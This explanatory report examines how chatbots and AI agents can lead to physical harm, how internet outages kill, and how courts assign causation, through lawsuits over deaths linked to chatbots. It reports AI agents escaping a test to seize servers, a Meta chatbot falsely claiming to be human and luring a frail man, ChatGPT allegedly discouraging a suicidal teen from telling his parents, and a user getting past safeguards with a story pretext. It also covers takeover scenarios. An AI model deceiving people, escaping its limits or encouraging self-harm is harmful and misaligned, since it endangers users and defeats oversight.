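# Can a chatbot cause physical harm, and how many people would die if an AI disrupted the internet?

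## What the question asks and the terms needed to answer it

A chatbot is a computer program that answers people in text or speech. It has no body, and people disagree about whether it can injure or kill anyone and, if so, how. The second question is how many people would die if an AI system disrupted the internet and the computing behind it. Court cases, inquests and accident investigations provide direct evidence about chatbots. Nobody has yet seen a disruption of the internet on that scale, so any estimate of the deaths has to be built up from smaller events.

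People began arguing publicly about both questions in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, saying its work was too dangerous, and Evan Hubinger, who also worked there, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, the CNN reporter asks exactly how software would kill 8.3 billion people. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Australia, sorted the proposed answers into five scenarios in the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* Astral Codex Ten's *How Could AI Kill All Humans?*, a blog post from later that year, says people often challenge AI pessimists with the same doubt, asking whether AI isn't stuck inside a computer.

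The same month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI agents might soon be able to take over the entire internet. He estimated the damage in hundreds of billions of dollars, not in lives. In November, a run of outages hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, the US Homeland Security Secretary said on television that a contact believed a superintelligence could be responsible, but that he himself was 98% certain the outages were not cyberattacks. The explanations that emerged were a router installation at the aviation agency, a software bug at the bank and a shortage of network capacity at Microsoft.

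Much of this argument concerns extinction. Injuries and death tolls are a narrower subject and easier to study, because they don't require imagining a mind far beyond a human's.

### Chatbots and agents

Engineers use the words "model", "chatbot" and "agent" inconsistently, as Law, Li and colleagues noted in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) before giving their own definitions. In their scheme, a language model takes in text, returns text, and keeps nothing between requests. An agent is that model plus a "harness", which is a set of instructions and tools. A tool is a function the harness can run, such as a web search. The model's output names a tool, the harness runs it and returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats until the model produces a final answer.

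Law and colleagues treat a chatbot as only the interface through which a person uses an agent. Discussing physical harm requires a clearer distinction, so in this report "chatbot" means a program that answers and takes no other action, and "agent" means an AI system that carries out tasks on computers by itself.

The same model can be limited to producing text or able to act on the world, depending on its tools. Suppose someone asks whether the freezer in the garage is cold enough. A model with no tools can only write about freezers, and web search improves its answer. With a tool that sends commands to the freezer, the model can change the temperature of the food by producing much the same kind of text. The difference is that this tool has what programmers call side effects. Law and colleagues give the example of a function that adds two numbers, which has no side effects, and one that writes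 changes into a shared store of code, which does.

Some products are both chatbots and agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that connects several models to a chat window, web access and other applications. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents. To qualify, a product had to have permission to change things on a computer, choose its own tools, and make at least three tool calls in a task without help. Twelve of the 30 were chat applications with such tools added, and nearly all 30 ran on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, which also power ordinary chat. A person typing into a chat window therefore can't always tell whether the system is only a chatbot or also an agent.

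The difference matters for harm because, according to Staufer and colleagues, chatbots often do damage when a user acts on their output, for instance by running malicious code, while an agent can do the damage directly. Agents can also work through people. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* describes a powerful AI with every interface that a remote worker has, which it could use to order materials and give directions to humans, among other things.

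### Three routes from software to injury

Software needs an intermediary to turn its output into a physical effect. The intermediary can be a person, a machine or a service.

A chatbot can lead to physical harm without using any tools if someone believes a wrong answer and acts on it. Suppose a man with high blood pressure asks whether he can take a cold remedy with his tablets, and the chatbot confidently and wrongly says yes. If he takes both and has a stroke as a result, he has been physically harmed, even though he might have checked the leaflet. Whether the law would treat the software as the cause is a separate dispute.

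In another house, an agent that manages the heating misreads a request and raises the hot-water tank's set point, the temperature its controller maintains, from 55 to 75 degrees. Water that hot can scald a child who turns on the tap. The controller is a small piece of operational technology, meaning computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, circuit breakers and refrigerators. The machine route to harm requires a connection to such equipment. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Scripps News that nuclear facilities are "air-gapped", meaning that no network joins their controls to the public internet. She added that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear facilities, got in on a USB drive. Somebody had to bring the drive inside, so the human route can supply the connection that the machine route lacks.

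Harm by absence happens when people lose a service they need, rather than through bad advice or a machine's violent action. For example, a pharmacy's computers go down, perhaps because of ransomware (malicious software that locks an organisation's data until someone pays). The pharmacist can't see a customer's prescription, and the customer goes home without insulin. The harm depends on how long the computers stay down and whether the pharmacist has a paper record or can reach a doctor by phone. Most of the deaths in a large internet disruption would presumably happen this way, so it matters exactly which services have stopped.

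### What stops when part of the internet fails

The internet is more like a collection of separately owned parts than a single machine, and any part can fail while the rest keep working.

The internet's bottom layer is cables, mostly optical fibre, under streets and across the sea bed. When one breaks, its traffic crowds onto the remaining cables, so distant services slow down or become unreachable, while a message to a server in the same city still gets through. *Xaminer* (Ramanathan, Sankaran and Abdu Jyothi, 2024) explains that one cut can affect a wide area because many network operators share the same cable. A cut to a single cable in Egypt, AAE-1, caused outages and delays in several countries. But the number of damaged cables is a poor guide to how many connections are lost. In the paper's model, earthquakes threaten about 60% of undersea cable segments, but these carry only 30% of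 the mapped links between network devices. Solar storms threaten about 15% of segments, which carry about 60% of the links. The model also found that landlocked Chad is highly exposed, because it reaches the undersea cables through a small number of neighbours.

Routing, which runs over the cables, is the exchange of messages by which each network announces the addresses it can deliver to. It has built-in redundancy, so if one carrier fails, addresses stay reachable through the others, as *The Internet Runs on Names* (2026) describes. This redundancy doesn't help when a company cuts itself off. In 2021 a mistake disconnected all of Meta's data centres, and Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were offline for most of seven hours, according to The Irish Times' *The internet broke again and we all shrugged*, but other companies' sites stayed up.

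The domain name system, or DNS, translates a name such as a bank's web address into the number needed to route traffic there. If the bank's entry goes missing, customers can't find its servers even if the servers are working, though a device that saved the number earlier may still connect for a while. A fault of this kind at Amazon Web Services in October 2025 disrupted Snapchat, Slack, Zoom and the payment service Venmo, and affected an estimated 1,000 companies. It also delayed flights, but The Irish Times noted that no aircraft crashed. Engineers fixed the fault that afternoon.

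That fault began in one cloud region, a cluster of data centres in northern Virginia from which other companies rent their computing. When a region fails, the programs and records in it become unavailable. Copies in other regions keep working if the customer has paid for them and they are independent of the failed region, which is harder to establish than it sounds. A company may spread its website across two delivery networks (firms that keep copies of web pages close to readers) without knowing that both rely on the same cloud provider for storage or for checking logins. A fault at that provider then stops both networks. *The Internet Runs on Names* treats the extent of this hidden overlap as an open question, and adds that delivery by name lacks the standard failover that routing has. Engineers call it a cascading failure when a failure in one system brings down others that depend on it.

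Identity services check who is signing in. If they stop, the data and programs are intact, but nobody can reach them. In 2020, Google's system for confirming accounts failed after a switch to a new system went wrong. Services that required signing in were unavailable for almost an hour, but people could still use Google's search engine without signing in.

If software updates stop arriving, computers keep running, and the harm builds up slowly as security holes stay open. A faulty update is much worse. In July 2024, one from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and the disruption took ten days to clear. The internet's cables, routing and name system kept working, as did computers that didn't run CrowdStrike's software.

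Plenty of physical equipment doesn't need the internet from minute to minute. A water pump with its own controller will hold its last set point during an outage. But an outage lasting days could affect the pump, because the people who run it use online services to order chemicals, call in repairs and arrange shifts.

### Taking over and taking down

Taking over a computer means gaining the power to run commands on it, while taking it down means stopping it from doing its job. The CrowdStrike update took down millions of computers, though no attacker had control of any of them. In July 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of an internal test and ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to IBTimes UK, they gained full control of one server, but OpenAI said the service stayed available throughout. Amodei regards the incident as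 a grave warning but agrees that no one was hurt.

A botnet, a large collection of hijacked computers under one remote operator, is a takeover in its purest form. The operator needs the machines switched on and connected, and their owners may never notice. When Sabin (2026) gathered reactions to Amodei's warning in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify replied that the useful question is what "take over" means operationally. The death toll depends on the answer, because control hurts nobody until the operator uses it, for example to lock data, flood a service with traffic until it fails, or change set points.

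The two aims partly conflict. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Sabin that a swarm of AI agents needs models and computing power to keep running, which an ordinary botnet does not. A swarm that broke the data centres it ran on would stop. This is a reason to doubt that a takeover would lead to a lasting blackout by default, but it gives little reassurance about an attacker who wants a blackout and doesn't care what happens to the swarm.

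### Counting the dead

An attributed death is one that a doctor, coroner, court or inquiry has linked to an event. Excess deaths are the number of people who died minus the number expected to die in that place and season had the event not happened.

If a region would normally have 1,000 deaths in a fortnight but records 1,100 during a long outage, the excess is 100. Coroners might link ten of those deaths to the outage, such as a patient whose home oxygen machine stopped and a family poisoned by generator fumes. The other 90 people had heart attacks and reached hospital late, or missed dialysis, and their death certificates name the disease. No single doctor can see the connection to the outage, so the two counts differ tenfold even though everyone reported honestly. Real gaps can be wider. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, the government's count was 64 until a study it had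 commissioned from George Washington University estimated the excess at 2,975.

The excess figure includes deaths from anything else that happened in the same fortnight, such as a heatwave or an outbreak of flu, and subtracts any deaths that the event prevented, for example on emptier roads. It also misses small effects, because chance alone moves an expected count by roughly its square root. If 1,000 deaths are expected, the count will vary by about 32 in either direction, so an extra 100 deaths would stand out but an extra 20 would not. About 170,000 people die worldwide on an ordinary day, so a few hundred deaths from a one-day outage would not be detectable in the total.

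To compare events of different sizes, this report also uses the person-day, which is one person exposed to a disruption for one day. An outage that affects two million people for three days amounts to six million person-days. If it caused six excess deaths, the rate would be one excess death per million person-days. At that rate, a one-day outage affecting six billion people would cause 6,000 excess deaths.

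The calculation is simple, but its result is unreliable. At ordinary death rates, about 125 people would have died during those six million person-days anyway, give or take 11 by chance, so nobody could distinguish six extra deaths from none or from fifteen. Any error in the small count produces a proportional error in the large one. The risk also changes as an outage continues. Stored insulin and hospital diesel will cover the first day or two, so more people are likely to die on the tenth day than on the first. Neighbouring cities can help a city that loses its services, but not if they have lost theirs too. For both reasons, a death rate taken from a short, local failure is probably too low for a long, widespread one.

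## Arguments over whether software needs a body to hurt people

People who think software can hurt someone without a body usually compare it to a person who works from home. A purchasing manager may never enter her company's warehouse, but lorries and forklifts move because of the emails she sends, the invoices she pays and the settings she changes on a screen. If an AI agent can do the same work, it can presumably have the same effects, and some of those could injure people. Opponents answer that people could still step in, because the lorries have drivers and the forklifts have off switches.

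### The remote-worker argument

The argument's premises are that a person can cause physical events, including injuries, using only a computer and an internet connection, and that an AI agent can do whatever such a person can do. If both are true, an agent can cause injuries too.

Hardly anyone disputes that people can act through others from a distance. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. Amodei observes that people already do many things on behalf of someone they have never met. He calls the lack of a body "the best possible counterargument" to his fear that powerful AI could take over the world, but doesn't find it good enough. AI could also take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, or speed up the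 design of new robots.

The evidence for the premise about AI is weaker. The If Anyone Builds It supplement lists four ways an AI might get help from people: paying them, blackmailing them, tricking them or simply asking. Its early examples include AI models that planned a storytelling event and invited people to it, and a model that caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. It also mentions that when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model that tended to flatter its users, many of them demanded it back. These cases show that a program's text can get people to attend an event, but not that people will do something dangerous or criminal because a program asked them to. Going to a parade only takes an evening, and the users who wanted GPT-4o back were asking for a product they liked.

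But people can carry out a harmful task without knowing it is harmful. A courier doesn't usually know what is in the parcel, and a laboratory technician who follows a recipe may not know what it makes. The supplement's worst case involves only a couple of assistants with access to a biology lab. The supplement also suggests that software limits today's robots more than hardware does, so a capable AI could do more with existing robots. AI companies might even put their systems in charge of robot fleets on purpose, and then the AI wouldn't have to trick anyone.

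Holden Karnofsky made the argument in 2022 without assuming that AI would be cleverer than people. In his Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he imagines a system that can do anything a human could do working remotely. Training such a system would take far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained it could then use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, more than 1,000 times the number of people who work at Intel or Google. Karnofsky compares the copies to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about the copies because we should worry about people in that position.

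Karnofsky's conclusion requires a lot more than the two premises. The copies have to coordinate, they have to be trying to overthrow humanity (he assumes this and leaves the reasons for later essays), and they have to survive attempts to shut them down. An agent could injure one person with only one connected machine, or one person who does what it says, and it could do so by mistake. Many good objections to the takeover story therefore don't apply to the claim that an AI could injure someone.

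### People and machines that can refuse

The opposing argument is that software without a body has to rely on people or machines to cause physical harm. A person can refuse, misunderstand the instructions or call the police, and a machine can break down, run out of fuel or have no network connection. A plan that relies on more of them can be stopped at more points.

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to study the most extreme harm AI might cause, human extinction. RAND published their paper, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2025, and Vermeer described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They set aside whether an AI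 would try to kill everyone and asked whether it could succeed using nuclear weapons, disease or climate change.

Nuclear weapons probably wouldn't kill everyone, even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, because people are too dispersed and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Disease is a more plausible threat, but a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. A few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide would make the whole planet uninhabitable, though carbon dioxide itself wouldn't.

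Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to carry out any of these plans. It would have to adopt human extinction as a goal, gain control of key physical systems such as missile launchers or chemical plants, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after the society that maintained it had collapsed. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

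RAND's work is therefore less reassuring about smaller disasters than its headline finding might suggest, because an attack that killed seven billion people would count as a failure by its standard. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the RAND paper also found that AI could cause considerable devastation if it were programmed to, had enough access to critical systems and had the power to make decisions. Those conditions limit the danger, but people can meet them, and a company that wants to save on staff has a reason to give AI that access and power.

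The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on extinction risks, objected that an AI wouldn't need to kill everyone to take control. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. The bombs killed about 1,150 people, and a country of nine million surrendered. The example shows that a population may give in after losing a very small share of its people. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and had more bombers, so it doesn't show how software would get an army. The Observatory suggests that an AI could steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people.

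Another objection is that people could switch off the servers. Karnofsky concedes in Cold Takes that this would make things harder for a hostile AI. He replies that it could recruit human allies to rent servers and property in their own names, or hide its activity on a company's computers behind what looked like ordinary work. His reply therefore depends on the AI finding cooperative people, which the sceptics doubt it could do.

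Suppose, for illustration, that a plan needs ten people to cooperate and each does so 80% of the time. The chance that all ten cooperate is about 11%. If the AI can make 30 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works rises to about 97%. But if the first person to refuse also calls the police, and the police have the AI shut down, there is no second attempt. Repeated attempts look easy given Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies, but risky given Vermeer's point about concealment. A plan that needs only one person works 80% of the time on the first try, so human refusal is much better protection against a catastrophe that requires many people's help than against a single injury.

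In his September 2026 Los Angeles Times column, *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, Michael Hiltzik argues that everything people attribute to AI comes down to human activity at some level. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face after OpenAI deliberately disabled safeguards that would have prevented it. Hiltzik quotes Vermeer, who calls forecasts of extinction "prophecies" because they rest on assumptions that nobody can test. Hiltzik also writes that the RAND team thought extinction threats probably should be ruled out, but this goes further than Vermeer, whose own article says it is "not absurd" to think that AI could one day kill us all.

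The column's most serious example is the American bombing of a primary school at the start of the Iran war, which killed as many as 180 people. Hiltzik writes that the military relied on AI to identify the school as a target, and he concludes that humans, not AI, bombed it. He makes a good case that humans should answer for the deaths. But by his own account, the software's mistake contributed to those deaths, and the people who could have refused to act on it went ahead.

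In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) also fears people who misuse AI more than AI itself. That may be a reason to doubt that AI will cause extinction, but it is a poor reason to rely on human intermediaries to prevent harm, because someone who wants to do harm won't refuse to help.

### How courts decide what caused an injury

Judges often have to separate what contributed to a death from who should answer for it. In English-speaking countries they usually do this in two stages, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes. They first decide whether the defendant's action was a cause in fact. Under the standard "but for" test, it was if the victim would not have been harmed as she was without that action.

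Used alone, this test counts too many things as causes. In the encyclopedia's example, oxygen in the air over England was probably necessary for the defeat of the Spanish Armada, but no historian would list it as a cause. The test also misses some causes. If two fires merge and burn down a house, and either would have burned it down alone, then neither fire is a but-for cause. Some legal theorists instead define a cause as a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm, so each fire counts.

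The other stage is proximate cause, which limits how far responsibility extends. The 2005 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* gives the example of a doctor who fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive. A child is born, grows up and murders someone. The victim would be alive but for the doctor's mistake, but the doctor isn't responsible for the murder because the death is too remote. Lawyers use "direct", "foreseeable" and "no mere coincidence" interchangeably to describe a proximate cause, although according to the current version of the entry, these phrases don't mean the same thing in decided cases. "Direct" is one of several loose names for a limit that courts work out case by case.

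The most useful rule for software concerns people who act between the software and the harm. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré distinguished causes, such as the dropped match that starts a fire, from background conditions, such as the oxygen. According to Oxford Royale's *Causation and Responsibility in Criminal Law*, they held that another person's later act breaks the chain of causation only if it is "free, voluntary and informed". The current encyclopedia entry adds that this person must also be seriously at fault, usually by intending the harm, and must not be acting on a motive that the defendant supplied. Very young children and people acting under a threat or a legal duty don't break the chain.

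According to Lipton's *Causation Outside the Law* (1992), Hart and Honoré believed that courts base these distinctions on ordinary judgements about causes. If they were right, the rules can help clarify arguments about AI that will never reach a court. In a real case, the defendant would be a person or an institution, such as the company that made the software, because modern law doesn't hold anything else responsible.

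### Advice, a changed setting and a stopped service

In the earlier example, a man with high blood pressure took a cold remedy on a chatbot's wrong advice and had a stroke. He might have taken the remedy or had the stroke anyway, so the but-for test could be hard to satisfy. According to the 2005 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, people often decide for several reasons at once. Advice can contribute to a decision even if nobody can prove that the person would have decided differently without it.

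If the wrong answer did make the difference, the man's own act doesn't break the chain of causation, because although he swallowed the remedy voluntarily, he was misinformed and didn't intend any harm. If his brother had instead asked the chatbot which remedies are dangerous with those tablets, got a correct answer and secretly given him one, the answer might still be a but-for cause of the stroke. But the brother's act would break the chain, because he acted freely, knew the danger and meant to do harm. Lawsuits against chatbot makers can be harder to resolve when the lawyers disagree about how free or informed the user was.

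Causation is easier to establish when software changes a machine's setting. Suppose a child scalds her hand after the heating agent turns up the hot-water tank. The controller's log may show the command and the time. Water at the old setting of 55 degrees can also burn, but more slowly, so the remaining factual question is whether she would have suffered the same burn anyway. The child turned on the tap herself, but she was too young to be held responsible and didn't know the water was hotter than usual. If a plumber had also carelessly left out a valve that mixes in cold water, both the missing valve and the changed setting would be causes of the burn. The same reasoning would apply if an attacker switched off a shop's refrigeration and a customer unknowingly ate spoiled meat.

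Courts would have more trouble with a customer who goes home without insulin because ransomware has locked the pharmacy's computers. The attacker removed something that would have kept her well, without doing anything to her body. Philosophers call this double prevention, and their usual example is a person who stops a lifeguard from saving a swimmer. Courts often hold that such a person caused the drowning. They are more lenient towards someone who fails to help, unless that person had a special duty, such as from having undertaken to help or created the danger. The ransomware attacker resembles the person who stops the lifeguard, while a cloud company whose service lapses looks more like a bystander, unless it had agreed to keep the service running. The pharmacist's refusal to hand over insulin without a prescription doesn't break the chain of causation between the attack and the harm if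 the law requires the refusal.

A large outage makes it even harder to attribute a death to a particular failure. Suppose a pharmacy's records and its wholesaler's ordering system both fail, and either failure alone would have left a customer without insulin. If she dies, neither failure is a but-for cause of her death, although she would have lived if both systems had worked. Courts mostly don't impose liability for this kind of double prevention. Such cases will become more common as more services fail together, so a count of attributed deaths could miss the most people when the outage is at its worst. An excess-death count avoids this problem because it doesn't assign each death to a particular failure.

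### Disagreements about facts and about the word "direct"

If two sides would still disagree after seeing a complete record of what happened, and of what would have happened otherwise, they are arguing about the meaning of a word or about who should take the blame, rather than about facts.

In *Death by AI*, Tuovinen (2026) searched three public databases for fatal and near-fatal incidents involving AI, and wrote that vehicles can cause death directly while chatbots may cause it indirectly. Someone could reject that wording and still accept every incident in the survey. But the survey also includes many Tesla crashes in which it is unclear whether Autopilot was on. That is a factual question, which the car's records might answer, and it affects whether the software was a cause at all.

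Summers and Coronado (2023), in *On Defining "Killer AI"*, tried to make "direct" precise by counting human reactions, the separate decisions people must make and carry out between the software's output and the harm. In the experiment they use as an example, a researcher repurposed a drug-discovery program, and it generated 40,000 possible chemical weapons in six hours. Before anyone got hurt, someone would have to make the chemical and someone would have to use it, which counts as two reactions. Under their rule, the software is directly responsible if the number of reactions is below a threshold, which rises with the severity of the possible harm.

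Summers and Coronado give no figures for the threshold and would leave it to a panel of developers, academics and legislators. Oddly, their rule could count the same two steps as indirect if they injured one person and direct if they killed thousands, although the software would have contributed in the same way. The rule may be a reasonable way to decide which systems need the most scrutiny, but it doesn't explain how the harm came about. They also sum up proximate cause as "but for", which merges two stages that courts keep separate.

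The dispute between RAND and its critics is mostly about facts. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* reports that RAND thought an AI would need widely used, generally capable robots to carry out an attack with a new pathogen, whereas the Observatory thinks an AI could hire or persuade people to do the work. Neither side knows how often people would agree. Researchers could get some evidence by having AI agents hire people for harmless but slightly odd errands and counting how many ask what the errand is for.

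## Deaths and injuries that followed conversations with chatbots

Doctors, reporters and families have described people who fell ill or died after conversations with chatbots. Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from lawsuits. In the complaint that opens a suit, a family's lawyers set out what they hope to prove and pick the passages of conversation that help their client. The company's lawyers do the same in their answer. Until a court hears evidence, the most reliable facts are those that both sides accept or that someone outside the dispute recorded, such as a hospital laboratory or the police.

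### Poisoning and overdose

In the best-documented poisoning, a 60-year-old man came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Audrey Eichenberger and two colleagues at the University of Washington reported the case in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* in August 2025. The man had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him, and he wanted to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. Bromide was once a common sedative, but it builds up in the body and can cause paranoia and hallucinations. The level in his blood was more than 200 times the upper limit of the normal range. He began hallucinating and tried to leave, so doctors placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. He went home after three weeks of treatment.

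The blood test leaves little doubt about what made him ill, but what ChatGPT told him is much less certain because the doctors never saw the conversation. They asked ChatGPT 3.5, an older version that he may have used, what could replace chloride. It included bromide in its answer and said that context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, so the man may have received an accurate answer about chemistry and applied it to his food. Under OpenAI's terms of service, users must not rely on ChatGPT as their sole source of factual information. The company later cited that provision in court, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*.

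Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old psychology student at the University of California, Merced, died of an overdose on 31 May 2025. His parents allege that he felt sick that day after taking one substance, and that ChatGPT advised him to take another for the nausea without warning him of the risk (ABA Journal, *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son's drug-induced death*). According to the complaint, ChatGPT also suggested a third substance he could add (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, 2026). The parents accuse OpenAI of deliberately removing safety measures to keep people using the product (PPC Land, 2026).

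If they can prove all this, the case closely resembles the cold-remedy example, because Nelson asked a health question, got a dangerous answer and followed it. But he had apparently taken the first substance before he asked. A court would have to decide whether he would have taken the second without the advice, and his earlier habits would be part of the evidence.

The parents filed their suit in San Francisco on 12 May 2026. One of the groups representing them, Tech Justice Law, has brought more than a dozen suits against OpenAI in California. A single court is handling many of them together (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). OpenAI's main legal argument in that proceeding is that ChatGPT is a service, not a product.

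### A fall on the way to meet a chatbot

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, had suffered a stroke years earlier and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. In March 2025 he was exchanging romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot character that Meta had created. That August, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters, who had read the messages, reported that the chatbot had repeatedly assured Wongbandue that it was a real woman, invited him to visit and given him an address in New York. His wife and daughter couldn't talk him out of going. He fell near a car park while hurrying in the dark to catch a train, injured his head and neck, and died after three days on life support.

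Meta declined to comment to Reuters on the death or on why it let its chatbots claim to be real people. Horwitz found that the character was still inviting users on dates four months after the death.

The family kept the messages, so there is a record of what the chatbot wrote. He probably wouldn't have been rushing to that train without the invitation. That makes the but-for test easier to satisfy than in most of the other cases, although a court might still treat the fall as a coincidence for which Meta isn't responsible. The chatbot gave him no dangerous instructions, but its messages got him to make a journey that was dangerous for a frail man, much as text about a nonexistent Halloween parade got people to go somewhere.

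### Suicides

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon writing to it about suicidal thoughts. He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found the messages afterwards and sued OpenAI in August. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, including the one he used. *When The AI Says To Kill* (McHugh, 2026) reports that the chatbot encouraged him to look for support at first but eventually stopped.

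One exchange is especially important for deciding whether ChatGPT made a difference. Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan where his parents might see it and stop him. ChatGPT told him not to leave it, and McHugh writes that Adam listened. If this happened as his parents describe, it resembles the earlier example of someone who stops a lifeguard from reaching a swimmer.

Eliza Orlins, a public defender, lists figures from the complaint in her newsletter, *Objection*. In the months before Adam died, ChatGPT mentioned suicide to him 1,275 times, six times as often as he did. That total doesn't show how often ChatGPT encouraged him, because it could include replies that urged him to ring a crisis line. OpenAI's monitoring system also flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, which is stronger evidence for a separate point, that the company's software detected the danger and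 the conversations carried on.

Adam's use of ChatGPT grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to a few hundred in April, and the share about self-harm rose tenfold. The chats may have made him worse, but the increase doesn't show that they did, because he would probably also have written more, and more often about self-harm, if he had been getting worse for other reasons.

OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025, saying Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT" and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at age 11 and that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. It also blamed his "misuse" of ChatGPT. Its terms forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm, and it said he bypassed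 the safeguards by claiming to be building a character for a story. OpenAI gave the court fuller chat logs, which are under seal, and said the family's excerpts lacked context. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the response "disturbing" and said Adam had used ChatGPT the way its makers had programmed it to work, Thubron reported.

Both accounts could be true. ChatGPT could have pointed Adam to help 100 times and still have discouraged him from alerting his parents, especially since OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. His earlier suicidal thoughts are good evidence that he was already at risk, but not that he would have died that April anyway. A bad answer is presumably most likely to harm someone who is already at risk. His parents' suit is part of the coordinated San Francisco proceeding,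 which was still going on in December 2026.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent hours on Character.AI, an app for conversations with invented characters, talking to a chatbot based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that the chatbot sent him sexually explicit messages and eventually encouraged his suicidal thoughts. The chatbot's last message was a request to come home, with no mention of death. A stranger might read it as part of the fantasy, so a jury would have needed the earlier messages to judge how he understood it.

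Character.AI argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech covered the chatbot's messages, but the judge refused to dismiss Garcia's case on that ground. In January 2026 the company agreed to settle several suits, including Garcia's, on undisclosed terms, so neither a judge nor a jury decided whether the app was to blame. Two months earlier, it had stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters.

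OpenAI's argument about earlier suicidal thoughts would be harder to make in the case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide on 22 April 2026. His parents say he had no history of mental health problems and used ChatGPT only occasionally until that January, when he began reading about Stoic philosophy. They allege that ChatGPT steered him towards nihilism and presented suicide in a harmful way. On 30 March he asked it directly about ending his life, and it didn't alert his parents in the 23 days before he died. The family also says police investigators identified his long philosophical exchanges with ChatGPT as a contributing factor (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026).

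The boy's parents sued in October 2026, and their case has joined the San Francisco proceeding. A police finding would be valuable because the police aren't a party to the lawsuit, but so far the public has only the family's description of the finding. Many people who die by suicide never had a mental health diagnosis, and a secretly unhappy boy might have sought out bleak philosophy.

### Killings of other people

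In some of the lawsuits, families say that a chatbot strengthened a delusion. Delusions can endanger both the people who have them and the people they are about. Christian Faith Madison, a 29-year-old mother in Alabama, came to believe that she was a religious prophet. In June 2026, her family sued over her death, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the belief even after she told it that she had been hospitalized for her mental health and feared she was delusional.

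Police said Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut, in August 2025, according to Fortune (2025). He had posted some of his conversations with ChatGPT on social media. Lawyers for his estate say the chatbot told him he wasn't crazy, that people he knew were trying to assassinate him, and finally that his mother was trying to kill him.

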